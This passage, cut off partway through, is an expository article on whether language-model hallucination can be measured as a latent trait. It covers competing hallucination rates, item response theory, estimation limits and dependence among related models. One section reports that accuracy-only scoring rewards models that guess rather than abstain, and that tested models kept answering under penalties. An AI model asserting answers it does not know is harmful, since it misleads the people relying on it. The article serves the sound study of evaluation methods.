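# Measuring the tendency of language models to hallucinate as a latent trait

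## What a hallucination rate measures and what would make it a trait

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text to predict the next word, and they can produce an invented date of birth as fluently as a real one. Developers and customers compare models by their hallucination rate, roughly the share of false answers on some test, and published rankings order models by it. Readers of such a ranking may infer that the worst-placed model has a stronger underlying tendency to hallucinate and will show it on other questions and under other instructions. Whether the rate supports that inference is a measurement problem, and psychologists have long faced the same problem with personality.

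The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection to using the word for language models, which is that they are indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything. This objection concerns the label and does not change the measurement problem.

### Two kinds of hallucination

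Machine translation researchers were the first to use the term "hallucination", for translations unrelated to the source sentence. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), summarization researchers then extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions from memory, the term also came to cover false statements about the world.

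The term "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. In a closed-book factual error, the model gets a fact wrong with no document in front of it. For example, it says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. In unfaithfulness to a supplied text, the model contradicts the text or adds unsupported details, as when an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them. Many authors label the two kinds factuality and faithfulness, while others call them extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the meanings of these labels have shifted relative to each other.

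An answer can be a hallucination by the standards of summarization and correct by the standards of general knowledge. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is told Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A model could therefore become more faithful to documents while becoming less accurate about the world. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A response then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices.

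Other definitions are narrower. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a closed-book answer as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) counts only answers that change when the question is reworded, and classes a stable falsehood as incorrect instead. A model that always repeated the same falsehood would then never hallucinate, so the definition itself would settle whether hallucination is stable. For question-based tests, the workable definition is broader and covers any wrong answer given where the model could have declined.

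### Three outcomes and three rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides responses to factual questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or admits ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

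Let C, W and A be the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained responses, and N their total. At least three quantities go by the name of hallucination rate, all with W on top:

- the error share of all questions, W/N;
- the error share of attempts, W/(C + W);
- the error share of non-correct responses, W/(W + A).

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, and separately reports wrong answers divided by attempted questions. Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of attempted questions answered wrongly. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all non-correct responses, including partially correct ones. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants, also divides by non-correct responses.

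Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 300 | 250 |
| Abstained | 100 | 450 |
| Error share of all questions | 30% | 25% |
| Error share of attempts | 33% | 45% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 75% | 36% |

Model A hallucinates more by the first and last of these rates, and model B by the middle one. The ranking changes only because the rates use different denominators.

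The same reversal occurs in real data. On the short-question task in HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined 83% of the questions and was wrong on 48% of those it attempted. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% and was wrong on 45% of its attempts. Bang and colleagues report errors as a share of attempts, and by that measure GPT-4o is slightly better. Calculated from their figures, the error rate across all questions is about 8% for the Llama model and 43% for GPT-4o.

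Someone who reads every output cares about errors as a share of all questions, while someone who acts only on the answers given cares about errors as a share of attempts. The first share equals the second multiplied by the proportion of questions attempted (for model A, 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.30). A model can therefore lower the first share by attempting fewer questions, without becoming more reliable when it does answer.

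The share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers comes closest to the everyday idea of a tendency. Jackson and colleagues define it as how likely the model is to give a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. As a measure of disposition, it has two weaknesses. A lucky guess counts as knowledge and is left out of the denominator. Each model is also scored on a different set of questions, since model A's 75% comes from the 400 questions it failed to get right and model B's 36% from its own 700. If A's 400 are mostly obscure questions and B's 700 include many easy ones, the two percentages describe behavior in different circumstances. No choice of denominator fully removes the difficulty, because two of the three counts can vary independently when the total is fixed, and a single rate cannot capture both.

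### From a table of answers to a latent trait

An item is one question or prompt and its scoring rule. If many models answer the same items, the results form a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) has a matrix of 79 models by 80 items, or 6,320 cells, of which 91 are empty because the output failed the format check. The three rates correspond to three ways of filling in such a matrix, all of which score a wrong answer as 1. For the share of all questions, correct answers and abstentions both score 0. For the share of attempts, correct answers still score 0 but abstentions are left blank. For the share of non-correct responses, abstentions score 0 and correct answers are left blank.

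A hallucination rate is the average of one model's row in the matrix of models and questions, and it can be calculated whether or not the results in that row have anything in common. Two models could each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, one failing on case law and the other on chemistry. Their rates would be identical, but neither rate would help predict the model's next answer in a new field. Calling hallucination a latent trait is a stronger claim. A latent trait is an unobserved quantity, usually written θ, that a researcher infers from the pattern across the whole matrix and that should explain why models that fail on some questions also tend to fail on others. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates θ together with the properties of the questions. Here, a higher θ means more hallucination, whereas in studies of ability it usually means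 better performance.

Traits come in two sorts, capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal difference: more of a capability never hurts performance, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

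A hallucination rate reflects both a capability, knowing the answer, and a propensity, answering when unsure. Models that know about equally much can differ widely in how often they answer when unsure. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.80% of the time. The Llama model hallucinated on 30.00% of the entities and the Gemma model on 58.67%, because the Gemma model abstained less often.

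### Four answers

If hallucination reflects **one stable trait**, models differ in a general tendency to assert things they don't know. This tendency would come from the whole of their training and appear wherever their knowledge runs out. Instructions might raise or lower it, but the models would stay in much the same order.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a closely related tendency, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of making claims about matters beyond one's knowledge. They gave twelve models about 250 multiple-choice items, made easy on purpose so that ability would not decide the result. Without any steering instruction, the models' scores ranged from −0.71 to 0.64 on a scale whose rubric runs from −3 to 3. The researchers then tried to predict success on 360 other questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied. Adding ultracrepidarianism to 18 capability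 dimensions raised the average predictive score (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.673 to 0.689 under a neutral prompt. The gain was small, and it came from information about the questions, not the models. It supports the idea that the dimension matters to performance, but does not establish that a model's score on it carries over from one test to another.

**Hallucination may reflect several separate traits.** Recalling a fact, recognizing that one cannot recall it, and keeping to a supplied document may be distinct abilities that training can improve one at a time. A single score would then be like an average of height and eyesight. The KGHaluBench pair fits this view well. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in artificial settings where the truth is fully specified. The leading models made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but still went wrong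 when they had to remember earlier observations or work out the consequences of an action. These results are consistent with separate traits but do not prove them, because memory questions may be harder for every model. The case for separate traits needs models whose ranking changes from one kind of task to another.

A hallucination rate can be read as the result of **a policy set by training and instructions**, which governs how a model trades errors against abstentions under particular incentives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, guessing can only help. Developers who select models by such tests therefore end up with models that guess. If an error instead loses L points, answering raises the expected score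 only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. When Kalai and colleagues attached rules of this type to SimpleQA questions, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose.

Direct steering has an even clearer effect. In eleven of the twelve models that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested, the level of ultracrepidarianism requested in the prompt correlated at 0.89 or more with the level they measured. For the twelfth, OpenAI's o1, one failed estimate lowered the correlation to 0.72. Training can also change behavior. Between versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, the refusal rate in HalluLens fell from 52% to 20%. But this flexibility has limits. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested still answered so often that they scored worse than a model that always abstained.

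**An artifact of items and scoring.** On the skeptical view, another defensible choice of questions would have produced a different ranking. The best support for this view comes from outside the study of hallucination. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. Good questionnaires include reversed items, so that an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". Many models tended toward the same end of the scale on both kinds of item. On the personality inventory, this tendency to answer regardless of content accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Questionnaires with few reversed items looked highly consistent, but the consistency disappeared once regular and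 reversed items were balanced.

A hallucination test that asks only about things that do not exist has a flaw similar to that of the unbalanced questionnaire. A model that refuses everything gets the same perfect score as one that refuses only the questions it cannot answer. The test can distinguish them only if it also includes answerable questions. This is an analogy, since Meyer and colleagues did not study hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) did, using invented concepts, and found that more plausible concepts drew more hallucinations. The correlations were modest, around 0.2, and were positive in all seven models. A test author can therefore raise the hallucination rate by inventing more plausible concepts, but if every model responds alike, their ranking may not change.

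### What each answer predicts

The four answers part company over when the scores of models should agree.

| | Across item sets | Across repeats | Across instructions | Across model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable trait | Models keep nearly the same order on new topics and tasks | Scores agree | Levels move, order holds | Items work alike in every family, and gaps between families persist from test to test |
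| Several traits | Order holds within one kind of task and changes between kinds | Scores agree | An instruction can move willingness to answer and leave knowledge alone | Families have different profiles of strengths |
| Policy | Order holds while incentives and instructions stay fixed | Scores agree under a fixed prompt | Levels and order both change, and explicit stakes narrow the gaps | Versions within a family can differ as much as separate families |
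| Artifact | Order changes with the selection and scoring of questions | Scores agree on the same items, less so on fresh ones | Rewording that leaves the meaning intact also moves scores | Gaps between families shrink or reverse when the items change |

Repeats are the weakest of these tests, because all four answers imply that results will agree when the same model meets the same items under the same prompt. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no spread in their overall index. This justifies running the test once but doesn't rule out any of the four answers. Bang and colleagues ran a slightly stronger test by generating new questions for each of three runs. They still found a stable ranking, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point, but they generated all three sets by the same method from the same or similar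 Wikipedia pages.

Agreement across item sets is stronger evidence of a trait, but differences in knowledge could also produce it. A model that knows more will make fewer errors on almost any factual test, so ranking models by the share of all questions they answer wrongly could give the same order on every test even if there were no separate tendency to hallucinate. Evidence for a single trait has to show that the agreement remains after controlling for what each model knows.

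## How item response theory turns answers into a trait estimate

A hallucination rate depends on both the model and the questions. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two with a formula that calculates the probability of a hallucination from the model's trait level (θ) and the parameters of each question. Most researchers who have applied IRT to language models studied abilities or the refusal of harmful requests. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes extending the method to dispositions, with items that test whether a model abstains when it should or stays truthful under social pressure.

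Nearly all the studies below define θ in the opposite direction, so it rises with correct or safe answers. Changing only the signs of θ and item difficulty converts their formulas to the ones used here.

### The one-parameter model

Take a response matrix in which 1 marks a hallucination and 0 any other response. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a 1 as

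P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of hallucinating. The name can mislead, because a high b marks an item on which few models hallucinate. A question about the capital of France would have a high b, and a plausible question about a treaty that never existed might have a low one.

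Suppose one model has θ = 0 and another has θ = 1, and both answer three sets of items.

| Items | Model at θ = 0 | Model at θ = 1 | Gap between rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 2.7 |
| b = 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| b = 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.7 |

The two models differ by one trait unit in every row, but the gap between their hallucination rates grows from 7 points on the first set to 15 on the last. Their rates are almost the same on the first set, while on the last set one model hallucinates more than twice as often as the other. If the models answered different sets, the one with the lower trait value could even have the higher rate. The model at θ = 0 hallucinates on 88% of the items with b = −2, while the model at θ = 1 hallucinates on only 27% of the items with b = 2. The error share of non-correct responses carries this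 risk because it scores each model only on the questions it failed to answer correctly, and these can differ between models.

The spacing of the θ scale is partly a convention. A one-unit step in θ multiplies the odds of a hallucination by e, about 2.7, because the formula defines the scale that way. Stretching the upper end of the scale and adjusting the item curves to match would leave every predicted probability unchanged. The order of the models is less arbitrary. Under the 1PL, a model with a higher θ is more likely to hallucinate on every item, so a single θ per model can't explain two models that reliably swap order from one large set of items to another. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses inversion rates to measure how far a response matrix departs from the ordering that the 1PL implies.

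### Adding discrimination

Some items separate models more sharply than others. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) allows for this with a discrimination parameter a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A larger a makes the curve steeper around b. For an item with b = 0.5, moving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the hallucination rate from 27% to 73% if a = 2, but only from 44% to 56% if a = 0.5. Vague wording or an erratic scorer would tend to lower a, because the outcome then depends more on chance.

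When every model answers every item, θ in the 1PL depends only on how many hallucinations a model produced, so it ranks models in the same order as the plain hallucination rate. The 2PL weights each hallucination by its item's discrimination, so models with equal rates can receive different values of θ.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first model's estimate was higher because it did better on the harder, more discriminating items. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, warns that ability in IRT is a parameter of a chosen statistical model and not another name for accuracy, a caution that also applies to a hallucination trait.

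In practice the overall ranking changes little. Li and colleagues had results for more than 3,000 models, and between 23% and 31% of them moved by more than ten places when θ replaced accuracy. Ten places is a small shift in a list that long, and θ correlated with accuracy at 0.99 on a mathematics test and 0.96 on a test of everyday inference. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both formulas to 166 runs of AI coding agents, and the two sets of abilities correlated at 0.995.

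The 2PL usually fits better than the 1PL, though not by every criterion. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination across items on all eight benchmarks, and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each. But the 1PL scored better on seven of the eight by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters heavily.

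A three-parameter version (3PL) adds a floor to the probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses. When the trait is hallucination, this becomes a ceiling on the probability of a wrong answer. For example, a model that guesses at random on every four-option question is wrong 75% of the time. Evidence that the third parameter helps is mixed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions and the benchmark here that is closest to hallucination. Li and colleagues found that it improved their estimates on the multiple-choice version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected free-text answers to the same questions and found that the improvement in fit did not justify the extra parameters. This may be because lucky guesses are less likely in free text, or because they had far fewer models from which to estimate a floor.

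### Fixing the scale and estimating the parameters

The data constrain only the combination a(θ − b). Predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every θ and b, or if we double every θ and b and halve every a. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) therefore imposes two constraints on the 2PL, one to fix the origin of the scale and one to fix its unit. The 1PL as written above already has a fixed unit, so it needs only a constraint on the origin.

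Researchers commonly set the average θ of the models in a study to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model at θ = 1 is then one standard deviation above that group's average, and θ = 0 does not mean an absence of hallucination. Adding twenty very cautious models to the study would raise the θ of all the others. For the same reason, values from two separate studies are not comparable unless the studies share items or models. Li and colleagues used shared models to align scales within their own study. They had calibrated their items in batches to save computing time, and every model had answered every batch.

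Item parameters would be easy to estimate if the models' θ values were known, and vice versa, but at the start both are unknown. Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method, estimates the item parameters first by assuming that θ has some distribution across models, usually a normal one. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) describes the normal distribution as a working assumption that another distribution could replace.

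The program starts with trial values for the item parameters, a and b. The probability of a model's whole row of answers at a given θ is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The program computes this product at a series of θ values (41 in *Microstate Response Model*) and averages the results, giving more weight to θ values that are more common under the normal curve. Averaging removes the unknown θ, which is why the method is called marginal. The program then multiplies the averages for all rows to get the likelihood of the whole matrix, and adjusts a and b until that likelihood stops rising.

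Once the item parameters are fixed, each model's θ can be estimated. Suppose a model answers three 1PL items with b = −2, 0 and 2, and hallucinates on only the first two. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the formula predicts exactly two hallucinations, about 1.1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead combine the answers with a standard normal curve and take the most probable value, about 0.3 here. Three answers are weak evidence, so the normal curve pulls the estimate most of the way back to the average. With several hundred informative items, the pull becomes small.

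The second step works with any subset of calibrated items, so it can put models on one scale even if they answered different questions. However, the method treats blank cells as uninformative, as if the tester had skipped questions at random. When the blanks are abstentions, as they are for the error share of attempts, they are far from random, because a model that judges its own knowledge well declines the questions it would probably get wrong. The resulting θ describes behavior only on the questions each model attempted. Scoring abstentions as 0 fills the blanks but changes what θ means, since a model can then lower it by declining everything. Statistical models that separate knowledge from willingness to answer avoid having to choose between leaving abstentions blank and scoring them as 0.

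### Which items carry information

An item's contribution to the precision of θ is its information,

I = a²P(1 − P).

The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the summed information. For a model at θ = 0, a hundred items with a = 1 and b = 0 contribute 0.25 each, which gives a standard error of 0.20. A hundred items with a = 1 and b = −2 contribute about 0.105 each, which gives a standard error of 0.31. For a model at θ = 1, the second set gives a standard error of 0.47. A test on which nearly every model hallucinates is therefore poor at telling models apart, even if it looks demanding.

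Doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples its information when its difficulty matches the model's θ. This benefit disappears when difficulty and θ are far apart. At a distance of two units, raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the information from 0.105 to 0.071, because the steeper curve has already flattened out. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also notes that discrimination matters most when difficulty and θ are close.

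In adaptive testing, a program uses this formula to choose each new item near the current estimate of θ. Li and colleagues needed an average of 48 items to estimate a model's θ on TruthfulQA, with an average error of 0.064 relative to the estimate from all the calibrated items. The short test therefore closely reproduces the result of the long one, but this doesn't show that either would predict hallucinations outside TruthfulQA.

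### Three assumptions that hallucination data can break

The 1PL and 2PL assume that one number per model, θ, accounts for everything its answers have in common. But hallucination depends on both knowledge and readiness to guess, so a model that knows little and rarely guesses can have the same θ as one that knows more and guesses often. The two would then respond differently to an instruction to abstain when unsure. Tests that mix recall with summarization add further dimensions, and θ is then weighted toward whichever kind of item is more numerous or more discriminating.

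Researchers can loosen this assumption. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and items on a plane, where a model is more likely to answer an item correctly the closer it is to that item. Two models with similar overall performance can then do well on different groups of questions. On the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one dimension was clearly not enough.

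Local independence is the assumption that, once θ is known, a model's response to one item gives no further information about its response to another. Ten questions from one encyclopedia page are likely to violate it, since a model that has confused two people of the same name may get all ten wrong. The separate claims in a generated biography are also likely to violate it, since one invented fact leads to others. A program that assumes local independence would count the ten answers as ten pieces of evidence when there are perhaps one or two, and would report too small a standard error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this assumption as more problematic for some AI benchmarks than for others. One remedy is a testlet model, which gives each respondent an extra effect for each cluster of related items. *Estimating LLM Grading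 Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses a testlet model for language models that grade students' answers.

The formulas also assign each item one a and one b for all respondents. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the item relates to the trait in the same way in every group of models. A question about a recent election may make older models hallucinate more often than models with the same general tendency whose training data include the result. Developers can also train a family of models to refuse one type of question, such as requests for medical doses, without changing how the family behaves on other questions. The b of an item about doses would then differ between that family and other models.

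### Why a good fit does not establish a trait

IRT software will estimate a θ for every model from almost any response matrix. Fit statistics then measure how closely the formula reproduces the pattern of answers, but they cannot establish what θ represents. Suppose that in some group of models the knowledgeable ones are also cautious, because the same developers invested in both. A single dimension could then fit the hallucination data well, even though knowledge and caution are different traits. The data would look one-dimensional because of which models existed at the time, and the fit would break down once someone trained a cautious model that knew little.

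A similar problem arises when items share a flaw. A one-dimensional IRT model could closely fit the answers to the unbalanced personality questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues studied, but its θ would measure the models' leaning toward one end of the scale. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also warns that a high average correlation between items can hide several dimensions.

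Removing items before fitting a model can also improve the fit. Li and colleagues measure misfit with the RMSEA, where values below 0.05 count as good, 0.05 to 0.08 as acceptable and above 0.10 as poor. Their calibration of TruthfulQA scored 0.069, compared with 0.139 for MetaBench, an earlier project that shortened the same benchmark. But they had first removed every item whose results correlated below 0.1 with the models' total scores. This step is standard in test construction and removes many faulty questions. It also removes sound questions that measure something different from most of the others, so part of the agreement among the remaining items comes from the selection.

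A model that fits the answers better does not necessarily predict better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted IRT to a mathematics test and a general knowledge test in several languages, and the 2PL fit the answers better than the 1PL in each language. In predictions for language models left out of the fitting, the 1PL did about as well as before, while the 2PL still had a large upward bias on the general knowledge test.

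Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes two generalizations that a score might support: to more questions drawn in the same way, and to the property itself across different wordings, tasks and conditions of use. Better estimators help only with the first. Li and colleagues tested this first kind by randomly splitting TruthfulQA in half and ranking the models on each half. The rankings by θ correlated at 0.992, against 0.981 for rankings by accuracy. Random halves of one test share its topics, format and scoring, so the result is evidence of precision. Comparing tests that differ in all three would be more informative about a hallucination trait.

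### How many models the estimates need

Test developers usually calibrate examinations on thousands of people, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of items and few respondents. More items make the estimate of each model's θ more precise, but the precision of a and b depends mainly on the number of respondents. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) calibrated 41,871 items with 12 language models.

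Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well estimation works under such conditions. They used simulation, in which the researcher sets the true values of θ, a and b, generates artificial answers from them, and checks what an estimator recovers. To keep the simulated data realistic, they took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks, then generated matrices under three common IRT models in 18,000 conditions. They compared four estimation tools:

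- marginal maximum likelihood;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters and summarizes them;
- variational inference, which replaces the exact calculation with a faster approximation;
- a neural network of the kind Zhou and colleagues used, known as a pseudo-Siamese estimator.

No tool worked well in every setting. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still ran but could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the set of models was small or the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. Language models' abilities are often clustered or skewed, since a study may include many small open models and a few strong commercial ones. According to Bulut, estimators in this work recovered item parameters poorly with 30 respondents.

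*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found the same two failures in two software packages. The widely used R package mirt returned no usable estimates with 2,000 or 5,000 items, and the Python package py-irt ran but was much less accurate than the alternatives. Adding models made the item parameter estimates more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of the ability estimates.

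The number of models needed depends on the formula and the kind of data. In the simulations of *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the 1PL needed at least 64 models to estimate difficulties accurately from right-or-wrong data, and the 2PL came close to good recovery only at 128. By that standard, the matrix of 79 models and 80 items in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* is large enough for estimating difficulties but small for estimating discriminations. In the same simulations, two models were enough for the 1PL when the data contained each model's probability of a correct answer instead of a single right-or-wrong result. This assumes that the formula is exactly true and the probabilities are nearly free of noise. A tester could approximate such probabilities by asking each question many times, but as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries to one model reduce noise without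 adding independent respondents.

Bulut's own simulation gave more reassuring results for difficulty. For leaderboards with about 27 to 54 coding-agent runs and items of equal discrimination, the estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96.

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers check parameter recovery by simulating data from their own fitted model. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* did this by fitting an IRT model to real data, using the estimates to generate an artificial data matrix, fitting the model again, and comparing the two sets of parameters after putting them on the same scale. The check can reveal that a sample is too small, but not that the model's formula is wrong, because the artificial data are generated from that formula.

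### The split-half check on discrimination

Discrimination, *a*, is the least reliable parameter estimate in a small sample because it can grow toward infinity. If every model below some θ avoids hallucinating on an item and every model above it hallucinates, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and *a* has no finite value. Such perfect splits are rare with thousands of respondents but much more common with a hundred, especially when the test has thousands of items on which they can occur by chance.

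Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their language models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. They repeated this over ten random splits for AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that test refusal rather than hallucination.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
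|---|---|---|
| Without priors | 28% | 38% |
| With priors | 68% | 76% |

Without further constraints, about two-thirds of the best items' apparent discrimination was due to chance. The researchers reduced this problem with priors, which are assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull extreme estimates toward the middle. They used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for each item's intercept, which combines its difficulty and discrimination.

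Some of the improvement would occur even if the priors added no knowledge about particular items. A prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would produce perfect retention but give researchers no basis for choosing items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests they mainly restrained the extreme values. Even so, the best items lost about a quarter to a third of their discrimination in the second half.

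The result matters for anyone building a short hallucination test from the most discriminating items of a long one. The refusal benchmarks do not show which hallucination items discriminate well, but the statistical risk comes from the shape of the matrix and would be much the same for any trait. A short test needs to be validated on models that were not used to choose its items.

### Why related models count for less than their number

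All these sample sizes assume that respondents are independent, but language models often descend from one another. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o mini appears under both its general name and a dated version name. Two other entries differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, less than either differed from itself when queried again (10.0–10.2%), so the researchers concluded that both names probably led to the same model. Models from different companies can also be related. The sample includes models that Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama.

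A standard formula for the effective sample size shows what correlation costs. If k respondents have an average pairwise correlation of φ, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine counted as about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would never count as more than about 2.6.

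That figure does not transfer directly to IRT, because Kohli's correlations include errors that models share because some items are hard for all of them, and the b parameter already accounts for those. In IRT, only the correlation that remains after accounting for θ, a and b reduces the effective sample. If that correlation were, for illustration, 0.3 among the 36 Qwen models, they would count as about three independent models.

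*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that related models tend to make the same errors. Across 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. A shared developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. On a second leaderboard, two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across developers and architectures, so choosing models from different companies removes only part of this correlation. These results concern which wrong answer a model gives, which a response matrix doesn't record if it marks answers only as right or wrong. They also don't measure the correlation that would remain in an IRT analysis.

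By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for rough numerical estimates, errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs. Across its four data sets, each with 14 or 15 models, the models' errors on the same items correlated at between 0.41 and 0.83. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a modest family effect. Similarity across all language models may also be a larger problem than similarity within families, at least for some tasks.

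Ignoring these dependencies makes item parameters look more precise than they are. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their own standard errors, which treat different models as independent, can fail for this reason. Near-copies also distort the estimates themselves. If 36 related models share a high θ and a tendency to invent case law, legal items will seem to discriminate sharply on hallucination in general, even though they partly identify that family. The average and spread that define the scale also shift toward the largest family. A random split-half check like the one on AdvBench and HarmBench puts related models in both halves, so it probably overstates how well the items would work on unfamiliar models.

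Splitting the models by family is a stricter check than splitting them at random. Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family, calibrated the items of a science test on the other 3,296 models, and then estimated the Mixtral models' abilities with an adaptive test. At the strictest precision setting, the average error was 0.091, close to the 0.084 they obtained with a random split. The item parameters transferred less well to models released after a cutoff date, where the error was 0.126.

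## Models that separate knowledge from willingness to answer

Suppose two systems take the same test. System X answers 90% of the questions and gets 70% of those right. System Y answers 45% and gets 40% of those right. Both give wrong answers to 27% of all questions (0.90 × 0.30 = 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27). If wrong answers are scored as 1 and everything else as 0, the one-parameter model will give both systems the same θ. But X answers 63% of all questions correctly and Y only 18%. If both had to answer every question and their accuracy stayed the same, X would be wrong on 30% and Y on 60%.

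A language model may give more wrong answers because it knows less or because it is more willing to answer. A single trait doesn't distinguish these causes, but several statistical models from psychology and educational testing have separate parameters for knowledge and willingness to answer.

### A tree with two steps

*IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) describes a class of models that treat each response as a path through a tree. In one example, people taking a test leave some questions blank. At the first branch the person answers or omits the question, and at the second the answer is right or wrong. Each branch has its own latent trait and item parameter.

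For a language model, call the first trait ω (willingness to answer) and the second κ (knowledge). An item has two thresholds, b₁ for drawing an answer and b₂ for getting it right:

- P(answer) = σ(ω − b₁)
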